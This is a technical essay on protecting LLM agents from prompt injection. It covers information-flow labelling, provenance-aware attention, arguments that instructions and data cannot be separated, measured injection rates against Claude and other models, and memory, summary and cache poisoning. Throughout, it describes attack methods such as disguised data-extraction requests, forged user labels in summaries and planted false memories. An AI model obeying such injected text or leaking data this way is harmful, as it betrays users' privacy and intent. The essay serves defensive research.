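A bolder remedy is to work out which inputs affected the answer and discard the labels of the rest. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) look for the influential inputs in two ways, one based on retrieving relevant text and the other on a nearest-neighbour language model. According to Costa and colleagues, the system then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. In over 85% of cases, the label was less restrictive than that of a baseline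 in which the model predicts the label by introspection.

If the model writes its final answer in a second run that never receives the stranger's email, the email's text can't be in the answer, and dropping its label is safe in the sense of explicit secrecy. The email could still have influenced which inputs the system kept, because it was present when the system made that choice. Choosing which of *n* inputs to keep carries at most *n* bits, which is far less than free text can carry but not zero.

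Other systems keep the original answer and estimate what influenced it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much a small change to an input would shift the probabilities of the next token. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that this signal vanishes when the model is very confident, even if the input decided the answer, so they use attention instead. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input that receives no attention has no effect, but that an input that receives faint attention can still have a decisive effect. Since a transformer gives every input at least a little attention, no threshold for ignoring inputs is completely safe.

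Sightline therefore accepts missing some of the inputs that an output really used, up to a chosen average share. It learns from labelled examples which inputs were used, then sets its threshold to stay within that limit. The researchers replayed attacks on an AgentDojo agent with the limit set at 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows, averaged by episode. A rule that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 calls that would have carried out an attack.

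That is a good result, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for text that doesn't resemble them, such as text that determines the model's action while attracting little attention, so I would not rely on the guarantee under deliberate attack.

### Tracking influence after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run for routes from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls. It first compares the text of the source with the arguments of the call, checking for a random marker it planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in each part of it. If nothing matches, it asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call with the source replaced by neutral text. This second test can catch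 an instruction that changed what the agent did but left no trace in the arguments.

The researchers wrote 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows (6.5%) and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios (8%). Most misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later.

Cai and colleagues report far worse results for FIDES, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. The false alarms are believable, since FIDES assumes that anything in the context may have had an effect, but the misses are harder to accept. Cai and colleagues say FIDES can't detect a poisoned search result that makes the agent choose a different tool. But if the model has read that result, FIDES's basic planner labels the next call untrusted, whatever its arguments contain. Their FIDES baseline seems to use a different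 method, which looks for known pairs of sources and calls. On the existing benchmark InjecAgent, the two systems scored almost the same.

NeuroTaint can't replace the checks, because it finds a flow only after the message has been sent. It is more useful for finding places where a developer's labels are too loose.

| Remedy | Does the guarantee survive? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Finer labels | Yes, if the first labels are right | No estimate of influence, so no error rate |
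| Regenerating from the influential inputs | For the content of the answer, but not for the choice of inputs | Less restrictive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases |
| Dropping labels with Sightline | Only on average, and for familiar kinds of input | 3.9% of real flows missed, half of unnecessary labels removed |
| Auditing with NeuroTaint | No, it acts after the run | 6.5% of real flows missed, 8% false alarms |

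### Disclosures that don't look like disclosures

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes three ways to get private data out of an agent without injecting any instructions. In the first, the attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In the second, the attacker supplies a list of true and false entries about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones, so the entries that remain are the private data. In the third, the attacker makes the request in one channel and collects the data in another.

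The attacks mainly targeted a prompt that tells the model to check identity and obtain consent whenever it receives a request for information. The model didn't recognise the attacks as requests for information, so it never started the procedure. They extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for earlier attacks on the same defence.

All the defences they broke rely on prompts or on a model's judgement. FIDES, which they didn't test, enforces its policy with ordinary code. The model only proposes a call, and the code compares the call's labels with the policy before running it, even if the model fails to notice a disclosure. They mistakenly say that the language model performs all of the policy enforcement in FIDES, and claim on that basis that it would be vulnerable.

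The deletion attack might still work on FIDES, for a different reason. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tidy the shared list. The planner could use a quarantined model to check whether each entry matches the private record, then delete the ones that don't. If the policy accepts yes-or-no answers, each deletion reveals one bit of the record. Explicit secrecy holds because no secret text is sent, but the attacker still learns which entries match the record.

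Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, also labels data, using ownership records such as the sender of an email, and checks every outgoing call in code. With FlowSeal, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

### Who may lower a label

Lowering the confidentiality part of a label is called *declassification*, and raising trust in an item is called *endorsement*. The ride request needs declassification because the hotel's address comes from a private document and has to reach two companies. It needs endorsement because what Sam is told has to depend on prices written by those companies.

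The model that plans the task shouldn't decide when to change a label, because an attacker who can steer the model could make it remove the label. *APPA* keeps the model outside the trusted computing base for this reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the labels and the code that propagates them in the trusted computing base. Anyone or anything allowed to change a label belongs in that base too.

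FlowSeal gives the job to the owner of the data or to a separate model, which compares the protected records with the outgoing text and returns "safe" or "blocked". Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record leaks unless this model makes a mistake. But the text it checks comes from an agent that the attacker may have misled, so security depends on the model judging that text correctly. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted once a prompt-injection detector has cleared it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

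Anyone with the authority to lower labels can be tricked into misusing it, becoming a confused deputy as Tymshare's compiler did. Suppose the assistant asks the user for permission to "share the booking address with Hexride", but an injected instruction has added a passport number to the address field. If the user agrees, they also release the passport number.

FIDES's email policy is a partial answer. Only a trusted context may override the confidentiality rule, so a stranger's text can't trigger the release. But that text can still change what is released, because the argument may come from an untrusted variable. A permission should therefore specify the exact value, recipient and purpose, much as Hardy's capability specified one file. For the ride request, the developer could grant such permissions in advance for the hotel's coordinates and the two prices, so the user would need to approve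 only the finished message to Sam.

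## Boundaries inside a single context window

Label creep would matter less if the model itself could keep parts of one context separate. The assistant could then read Larkcab's and Hexride's replies together without either company's text affecting how it uses the mail tool. Researchers have tried to build this boundary into the text, the model's training, the vectors that represent the tokens, and the attention formula.

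### Delimiters and role markers

The simplest method puts delimiters around untrusted text, as Spotlighting does. It had little effect on Li and colleagues' malicious tools. Role markers similarly divide the whole conversation, showing where the system's, user's and assistant's turns begin.

Delimiters and role markers are tokens, so a marker that an attacker copies into an email produces the same vector as the genuine one (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*). A harness can remove such copies from outside text, or use a random marker that the attacker can't guess. Even then, the model may ignore the marker. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) tested random markers on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Attack success fell from 21.3% to 2.1% on a set of classification tasks but rose from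 17.2% to 26.6% on maths problems.

### Training a ranking of sources

Codex ranks the roles in its context, and developers can train a model to follow such a ranking. They give the model examples in which a low-ranked passage contains an instruction, and reward answers that ignore that instruction. SecAlign, one of the better-known methods, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

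The model still has to infer from the text which passages to obey, and what it learns may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, another small model, on thousands of injection examples. Afterwards, 0.34% of attacks similar to those examples succeeded, but 17.77% succeeded on the classification tasks, which the model had not seen in training.

### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

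A model normally turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*, regardless of where the token came from, so the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. According to Pant and colleagues, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a transformation that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer onwards.

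An attacker can't get the instruction version of "send" by choosing different words, so the mark is much harder to forge than a delimiter. But the mark doesn't restrict anything by itself, because the attention layers still combine both kinds of vector. The model has to learn in training to obey one kind and only read the other.

### Attention that depends on origin

Zhang and colleagues' *provenance-aware transformer* also changes the attention formula. The application gives every token a number from 0 to 3, its *ring*, before the model runs:

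| Ring | Source of the token |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content that the application trusts |
| 3 | External content that the application does not trust |

The ring enters the model in two places. First, the model adds a learned vector for the ring to the token's embedding. If E(*t*ᵢ) is the ordinary embedding of the token at position *i* and O(*r*ᵢ) is the vector for its ring, the input becomes

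*x*ᵢ = E(*t*ᵢ) + α O(*r*ᵢ),

where α is a learned number that starts at 0.1. It can grow during training, which helps to keep the ring's contribution from fading when later steps rescale the vectors.

Second, the model adds a *bias* to every attention score. The ordinary score, *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*, has no term for the owner of token *j*. The new score has one:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d* + B(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

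B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings, and all attention layers share it. At the start of the security training, 14 of them are zero and the other two are −δ, where δ is a large positive constant. These two entries discourage the assistant's tokens and the user's tokens from attending to Ring 3. The entry for the user's tokens closes an indirect route, in which information passes from a malicious email into a trusted passage and from there into the answer.

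The system prompt's row contains only zeros because the system prompt comes first and tokens cannot attend to later ones. But if a harness adds another system message after a tool result, that message can attend freely to the untrusted text, and the answer can attend to that message.

Attention exponentiates the scores, so adding a bias of −δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^−δ before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. Zhang and colleagues don't give a value for δ. If it were 10, the factor would be about 1/22,000. An untrusted token could still cancel the bias if its ordinary score were 10 points higher.

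### Training and attack results

The researchers adapted four existing models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code to teach each model to work with the new components. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injected instruction. In those, the correct answer was the same as it would have been without the instruction.

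The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. Of the four sets of attacks, only SEP resembles the training examples.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Delimiters | 11.7 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| SecAlign | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the same attacks, without rings | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
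| Provenance-aware transformer | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. They are almost equal on familiar attacks, but the rings help on unfamiliar ones. The difference was largest for Mistral 7B, where the rings reduced the figure on classification tasks from 17.77% to 0.03%.

The researchers also tried two attacks that use the model's weights to search for effective text. One succeeded in 50.7% of cases against the original Llama model and 1.4% against the version with rings. The other's success rate fell from 48.4% to 1.6% according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives slightly lower figures. Wording can't change a token's ring, so Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by optimising it. But an attacker only needs the text to get enough attention to overcome the bias, and the remaining successes show that this sometimes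 happens.

When the researchers set the bias to zero in a trained model, attacks on the three unfamiliar sets succeeded 12% to 98% of the time. The Llama model did worse on every set than it had before any security training. It had apparently come to depend on the bias instead of learning to recognise injections, so a malicious passage assigned the wrong ring could be more dangerous than in an undefended model.

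### Can the model still use untrusted data?

To test ordinary usefulness, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each adapted model's answers with those of the original on 805 open-ended requests. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. The adapted models scored 49.5% (SmolLM2), 48.8% (Llama), 60.9% (Qwen) and 42.7% (Mistral). Without the first training stage, the scores fell to between 17.8% and 29.4%.

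These requests come from the user, though, and don't ask the model to work with a document in Ring 3. Tasks that do are more important for an agent, and the design makes success at them unlikely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses everything in Ring 3, including legitimate content. In the ride request, both quotes would be in Ring 3, so the assistant could barely read the prices it has to compare.

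Each training example places an injected instruction inside a longer passage and tags only the instruction as Ring 3. The rest of the passage stays in Ring 2, so the model can read it normally. A real harness can't tag a stranger's email this way because it can't identify which sentence is the attack. It has to put the whole email in Ring 3 and lose most of its content, or put it in Ring 2 and lose the protection.

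The same model also ignored every jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model produce harmful material) that the researchers placed in Ring 3, although they had not trained it on jailbreaks. They present this as a sign that the method generalises, but a simpler explanation could also be that the model hardly processes Ring 3 at all.

### Who assigns the rings

The application assigns rings according to where the text came from, without inspecting what it says. This is the right party to do it, since the harness knows which tool returned a result, but it adds the assignment code to the trusted computing base. Several ordinary cases are awkward:

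- A user may paste a stranger's email into a request, which puts the stranger's text in Ring 2.
- Many harnesses put tool descriptions in the system prompt. Hexride's description would then be in Ring 0, with the highest authority. In Ring 3, the model might be unable to read the description well enough to use the tool.
- Everything the model writes goes into Ring 1, whatever it has just read. If it copies an instruction from Ring 3 into its own notes, the copy escapes the bias.

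The last case is the opposite of label creep, because the model's answer gets a fresh label that may hide an untrusted origin.

### Rings compared with protection keys

Rings resemble memory protection keys in that something outside the data assigns it a number that the data can't change. Rings are stronger in one respect, because code can try to rewrite its own key permissions, but text in a context can't edit the table B.

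If a protection key forbids an access, the processor raises a fault and the program receives nothing, whereas a learned bias lets the access go ahead and reduces the weight of the result. The size of the reduction depends on the two tokens' scores, which an attacker can influence, and on values of B that training may have changed. The bias therefore provides weaker isolation than the "physical-level separation" that Zhang and colleagues describe.

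Rings also divide text by trust instead of by component. Larkcab's and Hexride's replies would both be in Ring 3, where B does not restrict attention between them, so Larkcab's reply could influence how the model processes Hexride's. The architecture allows more rings, so a developer could give each company its own, with a bias between them. The answer would still have to draw on both replies, and their influence could mix there.

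### A hard attention mask

Replacing −δ with minus infinity turns the bias into a *hard mask*. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so an untrusted token would get no weight, however high its score. Transformers already use such a mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones.

If the mask covered every trusted token after Larkcab's reply, including any later system message, the reply's wording could not change those tokens or the model's answer. This would satisfy noninterference for the reply's content, but its length could still have an effect by shifting the positions of later tokens.

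But the model couldn't report Larkcab's price either. Pant and colleagues make the same point, calling any model functionally useless if its decisions give untrusted content no attention. To get the price out, a developer could let the model read the reply in one part of the context and write a number there, then have the harness check that it is a number and re-enter it as trusted text. This rebuilds a typed gate with a quarantined reader inside a single context, and the developer still has to design that gate, although the mask can enforce the separation.

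| Method | Can outside text forge the mark? | Can untrusted text affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and role markers | Yes, unless the harness removes copies | Yes |
| Trained ranking of sources | Yes, if the model relies on such markers | Yes, though training makes it less likely to be obeyed |
| Separate embeddings | No | Yes, to an extent that depends on training |
| Ring bias | No | Yes, with reduced weight |
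| Hard mask | No | No, so the model cannot use it |

### The inseparability argument

Two papers from 2026 argue that no amount of training can create a dependable boundary within an ordinary model. Pant and colleagues start from a property they call *semantic-faithful control*. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u*′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The property requires that

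control decisions after (*s*, *u*) = control decisions after (*s*, *u*′).

Control decisions include refusing a request, authorising a tool call and writing to memory. The model may react to what a text means but not to its encoding, such as unusual characters or a meaningless string at the end.

Their theorem has three premises:

1. Untrusted text receives some attention in the computation that produces control decisions.
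2. The model can tell where a text came from only by examining vectors that trusted and untrusted text share.
3. There are infinitely many, or at least unmanageably many, ways to write the same thing, and the model has learned to treat them alike only from a finite number of examples.

For the second premise, they use a standard result from statistics. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

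½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

The first premise holds for any model that uses untrusted data. The second is clearly true of individual token embeddings, since "the" has the same vector wherever it appears. Deeper in the network, a token's vector also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions still overlap there. To support this, they compared 300 instruction texts with 300 user texts in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure of the difference rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at the ninth, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But two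 sets of vectors can be entirely separate and still score well below this measure's maximum, so the experiment doesn't establish that the distributions overlap.

The paper's proof correctly argues that correct behaviour on a finite set of training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on other inputs. Its last step then concludes that because the defence can't guarantee this, the property fails, which doesn't follow. A finite set of tests can't guarantee that a sorting program handles every list, yet some sorting programs do, and a proof about their code can show it. Proving something similar about the weights of a large model would be far harder, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

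Semantic-faithful control also does not necessarily prevent prompt injection. Under the paper's narrowest definition, two texts have the same meaning only if they differ in nothing but encoding. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, regardless of its encoding, would therefore satisfy the property. To cover injection, the definition has to treat an email with a hidden instruction as equivalent to the same email without it. The paper allows such broader definitions, but the point about finite examples still applies to them.

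The argument has better support as a description of existing models. Earlier researchers found meaningless-looking strings that turn refusals into compliance in several models, which directly violates the property. Pant and colleagues' own behavioural test provided weaker evidence. They tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and both refused every time, although their answers changed in length and framing.

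### The argument from forgeable content

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Bhattarai and Vu assume that instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens. They also assume that no trusted component supplies a verified tag, so the model separates the two using only the tokens' content and its own computation. They conclude that this separation is always forgeable, meaning that some text exists that makes the model treat untrusted content as an instruction "with non-zero probability".

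The proof is a sketch, and it nearly assumes its conclusion. It relies on the claims that any rule based on content is a heuristic and that attackers can cross the boundary of any heuristic. But a classifier that treats every passage as data can't be fooled into accepting a command, although it would be useless. If the harness controls the first 500 positions, a classifier that accepts commands only there can't be fooled by later text either. One could reply that position is then a kind of verified tag, but then the premise already excludes much of what a real harness does.

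The phrase "non-zero probability" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. A model that samples from all possible tokens gives every output some probability, including a harmful tool call that nobody requested. The conclusion holds whether the chance is one in three or one in a trillion.

Both arguments leave the modest conclusion that training alone provides no guarantee, which I think is correct. Bhattarai and Vu explicitly do not claim that every system will be compromised or that trained defences never help. Their conclusion also applies to a second model that guards the first, if the guard reads the same mixed text.

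### Which designs escape

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from their theorem. The first uses separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, connected only through a restricted interface. The second uses hard masks to block the relevant attention. The third uses an external policy engine, so the model proposes an action and other software decides whether to allow it. Bhattarai and Vu also recommend this third approach.

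They also exempt models with a permanent origin tag that outside text can't alter, and cite ASIDE as an early example. The ring identifiers are also tags of this kind. Such a tag removes the second premise, because the model no longer has to guess where a token came from. But untrusted text still reaches the control decisions, and the model still learns how to treat that text from finite examples. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ASIDE or the provenance-aware transformer, but they still lack the guarantee that it rules out for other models.

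### Injection rates on recent models

Since neither argument says how often attacks work, only measurements can. In an article on containing its agents, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and that 5–6% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

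1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The measured figure is lower, more likely because the chance of success varies between targets than because adapting doesn't help. If a few scenarios are weak and the rest are nearly immune, extra attempts keep breaking the same few. Rounding also matters, since a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%.

This variation is clearer in an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

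Claude models later did so well on the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures that Anthropic stopped using it. Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses attacks that participants in public competitions wrote and that worked on several models. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
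|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen and 0.0% when it called tools, as the ride assistant does.

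These rates depend on which attacks are tested. On a smaller, earlier version of the same benchmark, Opus 5's rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts, less than half the later figure. Even a very low rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. If 1,000 assistants read the same malicious email and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the probability that at least one does is about 63%.

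### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker will look for new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Anthropic cites the paper to explain why it also tests with adaptive attackers.

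One of these is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its interactions with models. It makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published results for an earlier version and for a stronger one that trained longer on more varied attacks. The *probes* in the last column check each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
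|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The figures are percentages of attempts. Opus 5's rate rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker improved, with no change to the model. With probes on, the stronger attacker still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against each model.

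Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, while a real attacker seldom knows the exact target and risks detection with each attempt. The rates shouldn't be read as forecasts, but they show that a low score against one attacker is little evidence of a low score against another.

The Fable 5.1 result partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a safety classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, none of which led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the most suspicious-looking requests, and the attacker, Shade, had no chance to learn Fable 5.1's weaknesses because Gray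 Swan trains it against earlier Claude models.

### Why model-level defence is still worth having

An agent keeps most of its flexibility when its model resists injections, because the model can read a whole bug report and change its plan as it learns more. With typed results, Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent completed far fewer tasks because its planner couldn't read the bug reports.

It can also help with flows that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose Hexride's reply includes a sentence urging the assistant to tell Sam that Larkcab's drivers are dangerous. If the policy allows free text in messages to Sam, no permission check will stop that message. A model that treats the sentence as part of a fare quote rather than an instruction will leave it out. Anthropic gives a similar reason for relying on the model where a product can't restrict the agent's surroundings, but warns that this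 protection will never be 100% effective.

Developers can add more layers of defense around the model. In an early browser test, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A later test combined the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. The attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7, so they were not aimed at this combination.

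Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently, because the probes inspect what comes in and the classifier inspects what goes out. Even so, multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. In the stronger Shade test, probes reduced successful attempts by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 20% for Sonnet 5, which was the most resistant model without probes. Many of the attacks that could fool Sonnet 5 could evidently also get past the probes.

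## Separating long-term memory and leftover state

An injection that succeeds once can keep working if the agent saves its text. Typed results, fixed plans and separate contexts control what happens during one request, but the next request loads what earlier ones left behind. Suppose Hexride's reply on Monday includes a remark that Larkcab adds hidden fees. The remark stays in Hexride's own context, and the fare comparison is correct. If the assistant then saves the remark as a note, Thursday's planner receives it before calling any plugin, with nothing to show that a competitor wrote it. Noninterference applies to a system's whole history, so the assistant can satisfy it for Monday's request alone but violate it across the two requests.

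### Where text persists

| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes and facts about the user | The model, or a separate memory manager that reads the conversation | The model, in later sessions | The user or the manager deletes or rewrites the entry |
| Retrieval database (a searchable collection of documents) | Anyone who can add a document | The model, when a search finds a match | Someone deletes the document and its index entry |
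| Compaction summary | A model that condenses a conversation when it grows too long | The model, for the rest of the session | The next compaction, which may copy its contents |
| Instruction files | The user, a project's developers or the agent itself | The model, whenever the harness loads them | Someone edits the file |
| Key-value cache (stored intermediate results for earlier tokens) | The software that runs the model | The model's attention layers | The software frees or overwrites the memory |

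Outsiders can reach several of these stores without breaking into the system. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentPoison, an attack that succeeded over 80% of the time after changing less than 0.1% of a retrieval database. Another attack, MINJA, planted lasting records just by sending the agent queries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning on two agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%. Attacks worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more readily. The agents also retrieved entries without checking their source.

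### Poisoned memories

A poisoned memory does harm only if the agent writes it, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures these three stages separately on six models. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, but can't access the memory or take part in later conversations. The study uses 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user, 500 aimed at what the assistant says in conversation and 200 at its actions.

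When the model managed its own memory, it saved the false conversational memories in 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. For memories aimed at actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% (Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4). In a new session, a memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved, the false memory changed what the agent did in 60–89% of related tasks.

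That last range counts only the attacks that succeeded at the earlier stages. Over all three stages, 3–66% of attacks changed the agent's actions in related tasks, and at most 5% did so in unrelated ones. Instructions telling the model not to save such memories helped more in some cases than in others. The best set of instructions cut the writing rate for conversational memories on Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%.

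In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems instead of models. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in new sessions. Each session had a fresh context, so the instruction could return only through memory. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 task sequences, after an automated search adapted the instruction to each memory system.

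| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

How a memory system retrieves data can matter more than what it stores. Graphiti always stored the malicious instruction but retrieved it least often. It keeps the full record of a session but returns only short facts about how things relate, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the instruction.

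An agent with a longer history is harder to poison. In another test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and mixed tasks from different areas. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

### What a summary loses

Compaction can erase the record of who said what. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the code and prompts that nine coding harnesses use to summarise a conversation. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first turn the conversation into one long string, with a text label before each message. An attacker can put a copy of the user's label in a web page, followed by a false approval. The summariser, working as intended, then records the approval as the user's.

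In 15 trials per harness, these five recorded the approval as the user's own in 87–100% of their summaries. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each message's role in a separate field that text can't alter, and none of their summaries attributed the approval to the user. Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, then gave pi's summaries to a fresh agent that could run commands. The agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. The counts were the same when the approval was genuine.

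A harness can prevent the forgery by altering any imitation labels before it builds the string. It can also check each statement the summary attributes to the user against the user's real messages, which it still has. That check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content.

Even when the roles are correct, the summary's label is imprecise, because under the join rule one stranger's email makes the whole summary untrusted. A harness could limit this by summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately and keeping each summary's own label.

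Summaries also drop rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a spending limit, then a series of harmless tasks and finally a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. For five of the models, a judge model checked whether the rule had survived compaction. These models broke the rule in 38% of cases where it had been lost and in none where it had survived.

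Most of the lost rules were specific to an organisation. Violations of those rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing secrets, rose by only 6, because models often refuse requests to break them anyway. Chen used a tight word limit for the summaries, and looser limits preserved more rules. An attacker can also insert an instruction to leave a rule out of the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the first version of this attack, but the most effective of several rewordings produced violations in 65% of cases.

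Chen keeps the rule outside the summary and reinserts it after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. However, a message forged to look like it came from the system's operator, placed in the recent conversation, still raised the violation rate to 17%. A rule that the harness enforces in code, like FIDES's policies, avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the model reading it.

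### Deleted text in the key-value cache

The software that runs a model caches the vectors that the attention layers computed for earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, showed that text can keep affecting the model through this cache after an application has deleted it. In their test, an agent explores a branch of work that contains an attacker's address. The application rejects the branch and removes it from the conversation, but continues with the same cache. The agent then has to send a sensitive document to the one approved recipient.

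The researchers ran nine versions of the test on each of seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. In 25 of the 63 cases, the model sent the document to the attacker even though the final request contained none of the attacker's text. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, keeping the tokens in the final request the same, the number fell to zero. To rule out an effect of length, they replaced the attacker's words in the cached text with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 failures disappeared.

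The cache held the leftover text in every case, but two models failed all nine versions and three failed none. The models therefore differ in whether they act on that text.

The problem arises only if the application keeps a session's cache and continues from it after the deletion. Serving systems such as vLLM are not affected, because they look up cached results by the text of the current request, which no longer includes the deleted text. Zhang and Yang leave open whether commercial providers' hidden caches are affected. An official rollback function doesn't necessarily help. In Zhang and Yang's test, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, correctly restored the earlier conversation, but it doesn't manage the cache, and 25 of 45 cases still failed. When the model was told to distrust rejected content, 14 of 45 cases still failed. Cutting the cache back to its earlier length, or restoring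 a saved copy, worked as well as rebuilding it.

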